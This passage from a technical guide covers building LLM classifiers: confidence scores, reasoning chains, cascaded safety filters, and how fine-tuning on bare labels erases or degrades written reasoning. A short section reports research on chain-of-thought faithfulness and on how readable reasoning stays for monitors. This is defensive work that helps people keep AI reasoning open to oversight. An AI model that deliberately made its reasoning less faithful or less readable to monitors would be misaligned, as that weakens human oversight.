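Changing the instructions also helped somewhat. When QwQ-32B wrote a reasoning chain, telling it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on one set of chatbot messages from 21.5% to 40.1%, though it generally still did better without a chain. Making Llama-3-8B list reasons on both sides raised its recall on another set from 15.9% to about 21%, but its recall was 44.0% without a chain.

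One exception is QwQ-32B on questions about Covid research, where it caught 70.6% of hallucinations with a chain and 26.6% without, at the same 1% limit on false positives. It already made few false positives there, so the threshold had few to remove. Builders should therefore measure recall on their own data at the false-positive rate they intend to use, because an accuracy figure won't reveal a loss of recall at that rate.

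### Token scores and stated confidence

At strict thresholds, asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works worse than reading the probability of the label token. A builder might still consider it for a commercial model that doesn't expose its probabilities. Chegini and colleagues compared the two methods on safety benchmarks, using QwQ-32B without a reasoning chain. At 1% false positives, the token score caught 30.6% of unsafe items and the stated confidence caught 10.0%. On five of the nine benchmarks, the stated confidence caught no unsafe items.

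The two measures mostly agreed on which items were more suspicious, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But a stated confidence takes few different values. If a model answers "unsafe, 95" for 3% of the safe items, the builder can flag all of those items or none of them, so no threshold will flag just 1% of safe items. Token probabilities have many decimal places, so a threshold can still separate 0.9991 from 0.9997.

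With a reasoning chain, the token score's advantage nearly vanished, at 16.8% to 15.5% for stated confidence. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, stated confidence did better, with 29.0% to the token score's 6.7%. Reasoning seems to hurt the token score more than it improves stated confidence.

### Labels that follow a first impression

Whether reasoning improves accuracy depends on what the labels record. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with six ways of reasoning on nine models, without fine-tuning them. The five test sets covered news topics, types of question, film reviews, irony and sarcasm. The table shows F1, averaged over the classes, for a direct answer and then for one ordinary reasoning chain.

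| Model | News topics | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 → 0.815 | 0.702 → 0.620 | 0.621 → 0.522 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.783 → 0.839 | 0.440 → 0.661 | 0.320 → 0.530 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.853 → 0.847 | 0.793 → 0.748 | 0.670 → 0.649 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.815 → 0.844 | 0.715 → 0.764 | 0.537 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.879 → 0.867 | 0.859 → 0.860 | 0.750 → 0.753 |

With a reasoning chain, two models of the same size moved in opposite directions on irony and sarcasm. Qwen3-8B gained a lot, but from a low starting point. Its direct answers on sarcasm were right only 32% of the time, with two labels to choose from, so the chain was largely correcting a strong lean towards the wrong label.

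Examples can correct a lean like that too. With four labelled examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's score for direct answers on irony rose from 0.440 to 0.607, most of the way to the 0.661 it had reached with a chain and no examples. Using both examples and a chain raised the score to 0.782. On news topics, direct answers with examples scored 0.860, more than the model had scored with a chain. Fine-tuning supplies thousands of examples, so some of the benefit of reasoning in an untrained model may disappear once the model has learned the labels.

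Longer reasoning helped some of the larger models. GPT-5.2 reached 0.794 on sarcasm with a long chain, and Kimi-K2 went from 0.564 to 0.689. More elaborate schemes could lower scores sharply. GPT-4o-mini's score on news topics fell from 0.828 to 0.480 when it explored a tree of possible arguments.

Guo and colleagues give examples of reasoning chains both helping and hurting. A chain correctly changed the model's label for "What is the deepest lake in the US?" from entity to location, and another led it to recognise "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" as ironic. But for "Who was Abraham Lincoln?", a chain changed the correct label, "human", to "description", which is defensible but doesn't follow the dataset's labelling convention.

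Financial news shows the same mismatch. Vamvourellis and Mehta tested three OpenAI models on 4,845 sentences that people with knowledge of finance had marked as positive, negative or neutral. GPT-4o answering directly did best of all the combinations without training on the task. Where every annotator agreed, a short reasoning chain lowered GPT-4o's F1 from 0.895 to 0.841 and GPT-4.1's from 0.890 to 0.776. Where only 50% to 65% agreed, the losses were smaller, from 0.561 to 0.548 for GPT-4o and from 0.552 to 0.504 for GPT-4.1.

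Some of the supposed mistakes were reasonable. Annotators tended to call a 1% rise in sales positive, while models with longer chains sometimes wrote that such a small gain meant little. An investor might prefer the model's answer, but it is still an error if the classifier's job is to reproduce the annotators' labels. *Does Explicit Reasoning Help in Finance?* similarly found little or no gain on headlines and sentiment, and a clear loss in picking out names, mainly because the reasoning departed from the annotation rules.

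Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that the longest outputs were the least accurate, which they attribute to overthinking. With GPT-4.1's longer chains, F1 fell from 0.820 for the shortest fifth of outputs to 0.490 for the longest fifth. But a model may write more about difficult sentences, so this doesn't show that length caused the errors. The comparison between prompts is better evidence, because every prompt covered the same sentences.

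### Labels on which people disagree

Sometimes the builder wants to know how divided people would be, for example whether 55% or 98% of moderators would remove a message. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven reasoning models on this, using three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another. Each question had answers from 100 people.

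After reasoning, all seven models agreed more often with the most popular answer on two of the sets. On the third, MNLI, five of the seven agreed with it less often. ByteDance's Seed model dropped from 70.5% to 61.4%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 43.7% to 67.2%. In nearly every case, the models' probabilities moved closer to the split in human answers, even where agreement with the most popular answer fell.

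To find out where these changes came from, the team gave each model the chains that other models had written. On MNLI, the choice of chain accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the choice of model accounted for 83% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the split in human answers. The chain therefore determined which answer was most probable, but how much probability the other answers received depended largely on the model's own tendencies.

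Most of the chain's influence on accuracy came near its end. The first 90% of the text explained 65% of the variation on MNLI, while the first 80% explained only 38%. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because chains usually end by stating a conclusion. A builder who needs to know how people divide between labels should therefore check the probabilities against several human labels per item, and shouldn't expect a chain to produce a good split by itself.

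### A head or a label token

When a bare label is enough, the choice between a head and a label token affects accuracy less than one might expect. Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared the two on a company's own set of 2,252 patents in five classes, and on a public set where each patent can belong to several of 14 categories. They trained with LoRA on a single 24 GB GPU.

On the company's patents, the best head in the main comparison scored 0.860, on a Llama model with three billion weights. The best generated label scored 0.853, on a Mistral model with seven billion. The head needed 12 million trainable weights, compared with 168 million for the generated label. There was no statistically significant difference between the two methods on either the company's patents or the public ones. On the company's patents, a McNemar test, which compares two classifiers using the items that only one of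 them gets right, gave a p-value of 0.24, and the 95% interval for the difference in F1 ran from −0.010 to +0.050. On the public patents, the p-value was 0.51 and the interval ran from −0.003 to +0.047.

Results varied between training runs by more than these differences. One of the head's four runs failed on the company's patents, and three of four failed on the public ones. The same head scored 0.785 on the public set in one training campaign and 0.858 in another. The two formats also used different base models, LoRA matrix sizes and optimisers, so even a clear gap would have been hard to attribute to the format. Alderete and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, varying the format on a single model. On a set of news articles, both formats scored around 0.92 in almost every run.

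The remaining differences are practical. A head always returns one score per class, while the results from generated labels depend on the output format the builder chooses. For the Mistral model on the public patents, answering with a structured list gave an F1 of 0.838, compared with 0.262 for single letters. Much of the gap came from answers that the software couldn't parse and counted as wrong. With one label per patent, the gap was smaller, at 0.850 against 0.753. A builder can avoid parsing by reading the probabilities of the permitted labels, as Chegini and colleagues did.

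Yousefiramandi and Cooney recommend heads partly because a head's scores can serve as confidence levels. They found that on the company's patents, the head's predicted probability differed from its accuracy by about nine percentage points on average. They didn't report the same figure for generated labels, so this shows that the head's scores are usable, but not that they are better than those of generated labels.

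A head is the natural choice when there are many classes, when an item can have several labels, or when the builder wants to leave the base model frozen. In a further test on the company's patents, a frozen model with only a trained head scored 0.865, compared with 0.848 when LoRA training changed the model as well. Other researchers had already adapted that model to represent whole texts, so an ordinary chat model might not do as well. On the public patents, LoRA scored 0.871 and the frozen model 0.833. A label token makes more sense if the classifier should keep its ordinary vocabulary output, either so that people can inspect it or because the same model will later write a reason.

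### The price of several hundred tokens

A model reads a whole message in one pass but needs another pass for each token of a reasoning chain. Rough figures for a model with eight billion weights and a 500-token prompt illustrate the difference.

Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 8 trillion operations to read a 500-token prompt. A chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second does this in 0.04 seconds, and the scores for a head or a label token are then ready. Writing a reasoning chain is slower because the chip has to fetch every weight from memory again for each new token. At two bytes per weight, that is 16 gigabytes per token, which takes 0.008 seconds at two terabytes a second. A chain of 300 tokens adds 2.4 seconds, so the whole decision takes about 60 times as long.

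The chip can process many messages together and share each fetch between them. Processing 800 tokens takes only 1.6 times as much arithmetic as processing 500, so the bill for a busy service needn't rise 60-fold. But each user still has to wait for 300 tokens to be generated one after another, which matters most when the classifier has to approve a message before the chatbot can answer.

The extra tokens may improve classification only slightly. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 used an average of 81,667 tokens per run, including the prompts, when it answered directly, and its average F1 was 0.873. With ordinary reasoning chains it used 170,244 tokens and F1 was almost unchanged at 0.871. With long chains it used 298,577 tokens and F1 rose to 0.890.

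Even when it produces only a label, a large model is much slower than a small encoder, an older type of model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Yousefiramandi and Cooney's three-billion-weight model with a head classified about two patents a second, while an encoder called ModernBERT classified about 90. They then trained the encoder to imitate the larger model's probabilities. It kept its speed and scored 0.845 on the company's patents, compared with 0.873 for the larger model. But the encoder had scored 0.852 when trained directly on the labels, so imitation didn't help on those patents.

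### A fast classifier in front of a reasoning model

A service can also use both kinds of classifier. A fast one scores every message, and a reasoning model looks only at those that the first can't settle. If the fast classifier takes $t_1$ seconds, the reasoning model takes $t_2$, and a share $q$ of messages goes on to the second stage, the average time is

$$t_1 + q\,t_2$$

In the earlier example, 10,000 of a million messages are unsafe. The safety model without a chain had a recall of 62.6% at a 5% false-positive rate, so it would send 6,260 unsafe messages and 49,500 safe ones to the reasoning model, or 5.6% of the stream. With the times above, the average would be about 0.18 seconds per message, compared with 2.44 if the reasoning model processed every message.

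The second stage has to clear most of those 49,500 safe messages. If it performed as it did on the benchmarks as a whole, it would flag 15.3% of them and 76.9% of the unsafe ones. The service would then catch about 4,800 unsafe messages with about 7,600 false alarms, whereas the fast classifier at its strict threshold would catch about 4,000 with about 9,900 false alarms. This estimate is optimistic because the messages that reach the second stage already look suspicious, and two versions of the same model will tend to make mistakes on the same messages.

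OpenAI suggests using its reasoning classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, for subtle subjects that smaller classifiers handle badly, for risks with too few examples to train on, and for cases where a well-explained label matters more than speed. According to TechInformed, the company also acknowledges that classifiers with large labelled training sets can still do better on some complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and compute-intensive to run on everything. It therefore suits the second stage better than the first. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which let the builder adjust how much the model writes.

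No setting on the reasoning model can catch the unsafe messages that the first stage passes, because they never reach it. In the example, there are 3,740 of them. Lowering the first stage's threshold would send more of them to the reasoning model, along with many more safe messages. A service can estimate how many unsafe messages it is missing by having people review a random sample of the passed messages. The sample has to be large, because only about 40 of every 10,000 passed messages in this example would be unsafe.

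## Measuring and preventing the loss of written reasoning

A service that keeps a reasoning model for difficult cases will usually want to fine-tune the model on the service's own labels. Most labelled datasets contain no reasoning chains, and training on them can stop a model from writing any even as its answers improve, so a team that tracks only accuracy won't notice the loss.

### How a label crowds out the reasoning

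Reasoning models write their chain inside a block, with one marker to open it and another to close it, and give the answer afterwards. Suppose the marketplace fine-tunes such a model on the amoxicillin listing and its label, "unsafe". The dataset has no chain to put in the block, so the training software may insert an empty one. The target is then the closing marker followed by "unsafe". Writing $x$ for the prompt and the opening marker, $c$ for the closing marker and $y$ for the label, the loss is

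$$-\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, c)$$

Before fine-tuning, a reasoning model almost never closes the reasoning block immediately. If it gives the closing marker a probability of 0.001, the first term of the loss is 6.9. If it then gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6, the second term is only 0.5. Training therefore starts by mainly pushing the model to leave the block empty, and every example does this regardless of its label.

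Some software leaves out the reasoning block instead. The answer then appears where the model would have started to reason, which also trains it to skip the reasoning. A classification head has no text in its target, so its loss doesn't reward an empty block, but it doesn't keep the model's prose from getting worse either.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, showed how quickly a model picks up the format of its training answers. They trained mT5, an older model with 13 billion weights, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 training steps, it also answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False". After 500, it gave one of those two answers to more than 99% of requests to translate a sentence into German.

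They then shuffled the labels, so that the model could learn the form of the answers but not which answer was right. At the start of training, the shuffled and the real labels pushed the weights in almost exactly the same direction. After 400 steps, the cosine similarity between the two directions had fallen to about 0.2. The model had learned the form of the answers before it learned to choose between them, so a classifier can lose its other kinds of output well before it becomes good at its task.

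*GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a reasoning model trained on bare labels. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-14B to judge whether a maths tutor's reply recognises a student's mistake, with the labels "Yes", "No" and "To some extent". Training raised the model's F1 from 0.62 to 0.72 with reasoning mode off, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.22 with reasoning mode on. In reasoning mode, the trained model left its reasoning block empty and then wrote out solutions to the maths problems instead of giving a label.

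Adding 1,000 synthetic examples restored F1 to 0.72 with the reasoning mode on, and every output contained a readable label. Bhalerao and colleagues don't report whether the reasoning also returned. It may not have, since a model can reach that score without it.

### Valid, empty, missing and truncated chains

To detect this loss, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, sort each output into one of four groups:

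- A valid chain is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the answer.
- An empty chain has both markers with nothing between them.
- A missing chain leaves nothing that the software can extract.
- A truncated chain begins but never reaches its closing marker.

The valid reasoning rate is the share of outputs in the first group. Twist and colleagues report it alongside accuracy on all outputs and accuracy on outputs with a valid chain. If the valid reasoning rate falls while accuracy on outputs with a valid chain stays steady, the model produces valid reasoning less often but is just as accurate when it does.

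"Valid" refers only to structure. A chain that repeats "This is a listing" ten times would be valid, and so would one that has no influence on the label. But counting valid chains needs no human judgment, so a builder can do it for thousands of outputs.

They applied these measures to four reasoning models with seven or eight billion weights: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B, and Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on chains from DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on 2,674 chemistry questions and tested it every 100 steps on 256 unseen questions. They also tested it on 256 school maths problems from GSM8K and 256 programming tasks. The results below are averages of two training runs that used each model's default format for data without chains.

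| Model | Chemistry accuracy, before → after | Valid reasoning, before → after | Main fault after training |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% → 54.1% | 73.0% → 0.0% | Empty (100%) |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4% → 54.5% | 57.4% → 0.2% | Missing (99.8%) |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0% → 53.5% | 73.0% → 0.0% | Missing (100%) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8% → 19.9% | 83.6% → 59.2% | Truncated (40.8%) |

Three of the four models became much more accurate while their valid chains disappeared. Their accuracy rose partly because they finished more answers. Before training, 27% of Qwen3-8B's outputs broke off before the chain ended and earned no credit. Its accuracy on the rest was 39.6%.

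The loss depended on the format as well as the model, and a builder can't rely on a model's default format to prevent it. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B lost all their valid chemistry chains whether the training data had empty blocks or no blocks. Llama-R1-8B lost its chains under its default of no blocks but kept 70.9% of them with empty blocks. On maths, Qwen3-8B had 96.3% valid chains without blocks, compared with 60.2% under its default of empty blocks.

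These results apply only indirectly to label-only classifiers, because the chemistry targets weren't bare labels. Each target had an explanation followed by the answer, all outside the reasoning block. The trained models may therefore have kept writing some reasoning outside the block, where the metric doesn't count it. A target of "unsafe" contains no explanation for a model to imitate, so the total loss of written reasoning could be greater.

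The loss doesn't seem to depend on one particular training setup. A lower learning rate delayed it, but the model also learned chemistry less well. Qwen3-14B lost its written reasoning in the same way. When the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on maths or code instead of chemistry, the loss tended to be worst on the subject of the training data. For a classifier, that subject is the task it will perform.

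### What an accuracy figure hides

Qwen3-8B learned only chemistry, but its accuracy on school maths fell from 95.3% to 79.5%. After training, 60.2% of its maths outputs had a valid chain, and 98.4% of those were correct. The accuracy of the rest follows by subtraction:

$$\frac{0.795 - 0.602 \times 0.984}{1 - 0.602} \approx 0.51$$

Answers without a valid chain were thus right about half the time, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the reasoning, because it combines truncated chains (18.2% of all maths outputs) with empty ones (21.7%). A truncated output normally never reaches an answer, and the results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that none of the truncated outputs earned credit. Every invalid maths output from that model was truncated, and its overall accuracy of 41.4% was exactly what its valid chains alone would produce.

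If the same holds for Qwen3-8B, all its correct answers without a valid chain came from the empty group:

$$\frac{0.795 - 0.602 \times 0.984}{0.217} \approx 0.93$$

So on maths, Qwen3-8B was nearly as accurate when it wrote no chain as when it wrote a full one, though it may have skipped the chain on easier problems. Almost the whole drop in accuracy came from chains that it started but did not finish. Twist and colleagues suggest that such models may simply be forgetting to reason before they answer, but that fault reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy less.

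The valid maths chains that Qwen3-8B still wrote after training were mostly sound. GPT-5-mini checked 100 of them step by step, along with 100 from before training, and judged 92% of the later chains and 94% of the earlier ones correct.

Keeping the chains doesn't always preserve accuracy. When Llama-R1-8B's training data included empty blocks, all its maths outputs still had valid chains, but accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. When the data had no blocks, only 58.6% of them had valid chains, and accuracy was almost the same, at 69.9%.

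### Leaving the empty block out of the loss

A simple remedy is to mask the empty block, which means that the model still reads it during training but the loss ignores it. For the amoxicillin listing, this removes the first term of the loss and leaves

$$-\log p(y \mid x, c)$$

The model still learns that "unsafe" is the right label, but gets no direct reward for closing the block early. Twist and colleagues masked only the block in one version and also masked the prompt in another, called response-only training. Both use the original data, without extra chains.

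For comparison, they had GPT-5-mini write reasoning chains for the training data, a method called distillation from a teacher. They gave the teacher each question with its answer, and it summarised the steps between them. This produced usable chains for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples. The table gives the valid reasoning rate on chemistry, followed by accuracy.

| Model | Default training | Block masked | Response only | Teacher's chains |
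|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% / 54% | 81% / 43% | 83% / 45% | 99% / 51% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0% / 55% | 62% / 42% | 54% / 39% | 98% / 55% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% / 54% | 75% / 44% | 82% / 50% | 98% / 45% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 59% / 20% | 62% / 21% | 71% / 32% | 24% / 11% |

Masking preserved most chains in three models, but it lowered accuracy on the new task by 4 to 16 points. Truncation again explains much of the drop. When Qwen3-8B trained with the block masked, 18% of its chemistry chains were cut off. On the questions where it finished, it was right 52.5% of the time, close to the 54.1% it reached by default with no chains. With only 256 questions, these accuracies have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the smaller differences between methods may be noise.

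Both masks restored Qwen3-8B to over 99% valid reasoning chains and 96.5% accuracy on school maths, a subject unrelated to the training.

Neither masking nor the teacher's chains worked well for Olmo-3-7B. Its valid rate on maths was 45% after default training, 69% with the empty block masked, 53% with response-only training and 22% with the teacher's chains. Masking is meant to correct the practice of leaving the empty block in the loss, but that practice gave the highest rate, 80%, so masking is not reliably better.

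The cause of truncation also differed by subject. After default training, most of the chemistry chains that Olmo-3-7B failed to finish had reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Nearly all the unfinished maths chains stopped far short of that limit because the model generated its end-of-text marker mid-chain. A higher limit might recover some of the chemistry answers, but it would not help with the maths chains that ended early.

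None of these experiments masked the block in front of a bare label. A classifier trained that way would learn to give the label after an empty block, but in use it would have to give the label after a full chain of reasoning. The longer chemistry targets have the same mismatch, but they at least keep the model in practice at writing explanations. A classification head has no block to mask, so it needs a different remedy.

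### Using the model as its own teacher

Masking removes the reward for an empty chain of reasoning but doesn't reward a good one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) supplies that reward using two copies of the same model, so it doesn't need another company's model. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a correct answer and an instruction to respond in its own words, including its thinking.

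The student writes a full response. At each token, training compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token, and moves the student's towards the teacher's. In symbols, with $d$ for the correct answer, the method reduces the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, d)\big)$$

which is zero when the two copies would write the same text. The theory calls for this direction, but swapping the two sides worked better in practice. Because the teacher normally writes a chain before answering, copying it doesn't teach the student to stop.

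Shenfeld and colleagues tested self-distillation on the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B, using medical questions whose training answers contained no reasoning chains. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened the average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept the average at 4,180 tokens. This is encouraging, since the same model did so badly with masking and borrowed chains, but those tests used different data, and output length is only a rough measure of how much reasoning the model kept.

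The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs a model that can make good use of the answer in its prompt. On science questions, a three-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary training. Some student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although their prompts included no such text. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues which found that self-distillation can harm mathematical reasoning because it discourages a model from expressing uncertainty as it works.

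### When a head ruins the prose

A classification head can do more damage than an empty block because its training loss changes the layers that the unembedding relies on. This can leave the model unable to write at all.

Yoon and colleagues tracked this in Llama-3.1-8B over successive epochs, or passes through the training data. After each epoch, they asked the model for responses in a set format and counted how many their software could read. After the eleventh epoch, the software could read almost none. A typical output from the thirteenth begins "Pom Pomuppy Pom Pom".

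The label in the text began to diverge from the head's label much earlier, as soon as training started. The paper treats this as early damage to the text. It could also mean that the head was learning the dataset's labels while the text kept expressing the model's original opinion. The prose would then be intact, but it would no longer explain the head's decision.

It is hard to say how soon a builder should expect nonsense, because the appendix that the paper cites for details of this run contains only standard deviations for other results. When Yoon and colleagues trained their own remedy to predict deaths, they chose the checkpoint from the fifth epoch, well before the text collapsed in this run. A builder who stops that early might never see nonsense like "Pom", but the classification head's prediction might still not match the model's text.

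### One model with two outputs

Their remedy, CLSGen, keeps the unembedding and adds a classification head beside it. Both use the same layers. The prompt ends with "Reasoning:", and the head reads the hidden state $h_n$ at its last token. The unembedding then generates an explanation followed by a label in words, such as "1:death". Training adds the two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{head}}$$

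If an update improves the classification head but makes the written explanations worse, the first term of the loss rises and counteracts the change. Another model wrote the explanations used for training, trying each example up to five times until its label matched the true one. Examples without a match were discarded, which removed 46% of the patients in the development data who died within 30 days, compared with 1.4% of those who survived. The deaths that remain are probably those where the hospital's notes contained some warning.

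The model kept its ability to write text. At least 97.6% of outputs followed the required format on every task, and another language model judged more than 99% of them readable. The classification results are less impressive. They are measured by AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Task | CLSGen | Small convolutional network | Untrained Llama, vote of ten answers |
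|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.746 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.857 | 0.836 | 0.716 |
| Whether a study supports a claim | 0.946 | 0.853 | 0.938 |

A convolutional network is a much older design that looks for short patterns of words. On 30-day mortality, it tied with CLSGen, an eight-billion-weight model that had trained for about five days on four large chips. CLSGen's advantage on this task is that it also writes an explanation, so its value here depends largely on whether the explanation matches the score.

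Yoon and colleagues compared the head's label with the label in the text using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.87 for the scientific claims, but only about 0.61 for deaths within either 30 or 90 days.

When an outcome is rare, the head and the text can have a kappa of 0.61 and still disagree about many of the patients predicted to die. At the default threshold, the head's precision and recall imply that it predicts death for about 1% of patients. Suppose that out of 10,000 patients, the head and the text each predict 100 deaths and agree on 61 of them. They would give the same label to 99.2% of all patients, compared with 98.0% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.61. But for 39 of the 100 patients the head predicts will die, the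 accompanying text would predict survival.

The paper also reports that the explanation contradicted the text's own label in only 0.03% of the 30-day cases. This consistency within the text doesn't show that the explanation accounts for the head's score. The head produces its score before the model writes the explanation, so the explanation is post-hoc with respect to the score, even though it comes before the label in the text. A hospital using such a system should at least withhold the explanation and alert a doctor when the head's label differs from the text's.

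The results also include no model trained with a head alone, although CLSGen is meant to improve on that method, so we can't tell whether preserving the text lowers accuracy, raises it or makes no difference.

An earlier study of scalar reward models offers a partial answer. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, also kept the unembedding, added a one-number head and trained both together. They used a weight $\alpha$ to balance the two losses:

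$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

They trained a model with two billion weights on 400,000 pairs of responses and measured how often it gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. With a head alone, it was right on 72.1% of similar pairs and 73.4% of pairs from a different source, which tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Adding the text loss raised accuracy slightly on the similar pairs, to 73.2%, and more on the pairs from the different source, to 79.8%.

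Freezing the layers would fully preserve the model's ability to write, but in the same study a frozen model with a trained head reached only 63.8% on similar pairs. Yousefiramandi and Cooney's frozen patent classifier did far better, but its base wasn't an ordinary chat model. For an ordinary chat model, training with both losses looks like the better choice, provided that someone checks whether the model's text agrees with the head's output.

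### Chains that survive but matter less

After fine-tuning, a model can keep writing chains of thought but stop relying on them. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju appear to be the first to study this closely, in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). They found "little to no" earlier work on how fine-tuning affects reasoning.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on each of three datasets: medical exam questions, common-sense questions about short passages, and GSM8K. Only the GSM8K training answers contained reasoning. They then tested each model on all three datasets and on a second medical one. In each test, they asked for a chain of thought and applied three of Lanham and colleagues' edits to it: cutting it short, rewording it, and replacing part of it with filler. For each edit, they counted how often the answer stayed the same.

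After training on the medical or the common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B generally kept its answer more often when steps in its written reasoning were removed or replaced with filler, so its answers depended less on what it wrote. On average, its answers also changed more often when the reasoning was reworded, which suggests that they depended more on the exact words. The GPT models changed very little. Lobo and colleagues attribute this to their size, since a larger model needs smaller adjustments to learn a new task.

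Some of the damage to Llama-3-8B was obvious. Given a patient with pain and blurred vision in one eye, the fine-tuned model wrote step after step saying that the patient had pain or blurry vision and that this was serious. This fault would not show up in the structural count, because a repetitive chain is still valid if it is complete. The original model's chain was also flawed, since it argued for herpes simplex and then chose herpes zoster.

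The study has several limits. Llama-3-8B was the only small model, and the team trained it in a compressed four-bit form. The GSM8K training data included reasoning steps, because training on answers alone didn't improve accuracy, so differences between GSM8K and the other datasets could come from the subject or from the kind of training target. Lobo and colleagues also warn that tests of faithfulness are still at an early stage. But the overall pattern didn't change when they varied the size of the LoRA matrices.

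A drop in dependence is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on medical questions may teach a model to answer them directly, so it needs a written chain less, just as larger models do on easy science questions. The chain would then explain less of the decision, but the model's ability to reason might be unharmed. A builder can check that ability by testing the model on problems it still can't answer without written steps.

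Later work suggests that a chain can get worse on one measure of its value but not on another. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined training that shortens chains. This training usually made the chains less useful for predicting the model's answers to related questions, though some methods cut chain length by 40% to 65% without this loss. The models still acknowledged misleading influences about as often as before. A shorter chain is therefore a reason to run more tests, but is not by itself evidence of harm.

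Some of the damage may also be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about the output that follows. In three models with degraded chains, this restored most or all of what a monitor could learn from reading them. A builder who discovers the loss late may not have to start again, but repairing the chains requires more training and testing.

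### What to measure before and after training

The measurements have to start before training, because the original model's results are the only basis for comparison. A few hundred items from the target task, and as many from an unrelated one, are enough to detect a large loss. With 256 items, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

1. Fix the prompt, the chat template and the output limit, and record whether the training data contain empty blocks or none. Changing any of these can change the valid reasoning rate.
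2. Count valid, empty, missing and truncated chains. Separate the chains that hit the output limit from those that stopped early, since a higher limit can help only the former.
3. Calculate accuracy for all outputs and for each of these groups. Do the same for each label, because a rare one can fail without much effect on the total.
4. Read about fifty chains, looking for repetition and for steps that have nothing to do with the item.
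5. Ask for answers without a chain, then cut chains short and plant mistakes in them. If fewer labels change after training and direct answers have improved, the model may simply need its chain less.
6. For a classification head, generate text from the same weights through the original unembedding. Count the outputs that follow the requested format, and compare their labels with the head's, looking separately at the items that the head marks as positive.
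7. Train a version with the head alone on the same data. Without it, nobody can say what keeping the text costs.
8. Repeat the counts at every saved checkpoint. Qwen3-8B's valid chemistry chains had fallen to about 10% a fifth of the way through training, so a builder who waits for the final model may find that the useful checkpoint is long past.

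## Training on reasons as well as labels

Masking an empty reasoning block, or adding a text loss beside a classification head, preserves the model's existing ability to write prose. A builder can go further and include reasons in the training data. The target for the amoxicillin listing would then be "unsafe" plus a sentence about prescriptions. Some builders do this so that moderators can read the model's reasons. Others do it only because it can make the labels more accurate, and they drop the reasons once training ends.

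The builder has to decide who writes the reasons, where they go relative to the label, and whether the finished classifier generates them.

### Who writes the reasons

People wrote the first large collections of explanations. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added human explanations to a dataset that labels how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. They trained models on the explanations and had the models produce their own at test time. The drawback is the labour, since writing 29,000 explanations at half a minute per sentence would take about 240 hours.

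A larger model can write the reasons instead, which researchers call rationale distillation. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), a T5 model with 770 million weights learned from a large model's reasons as well as from labels. On one benchmark, it beat PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights prompted with a few examples, using only 80% of the training data. The same T5 trained on labels alone struggled to match PaLM even with all of the data.

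The student may also learn the teacher's mistakes. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (Lin, Patel and Constantinides, 2025), a large model wrote reasons for questions about which sensors detect which machine faults. An automatic checker found support in trusted sources for 71% of the facts in a sample of 700. A benchmark drawn from published engineering standards scored only 70% on the same check, so the checker probably missed a good deal of support.

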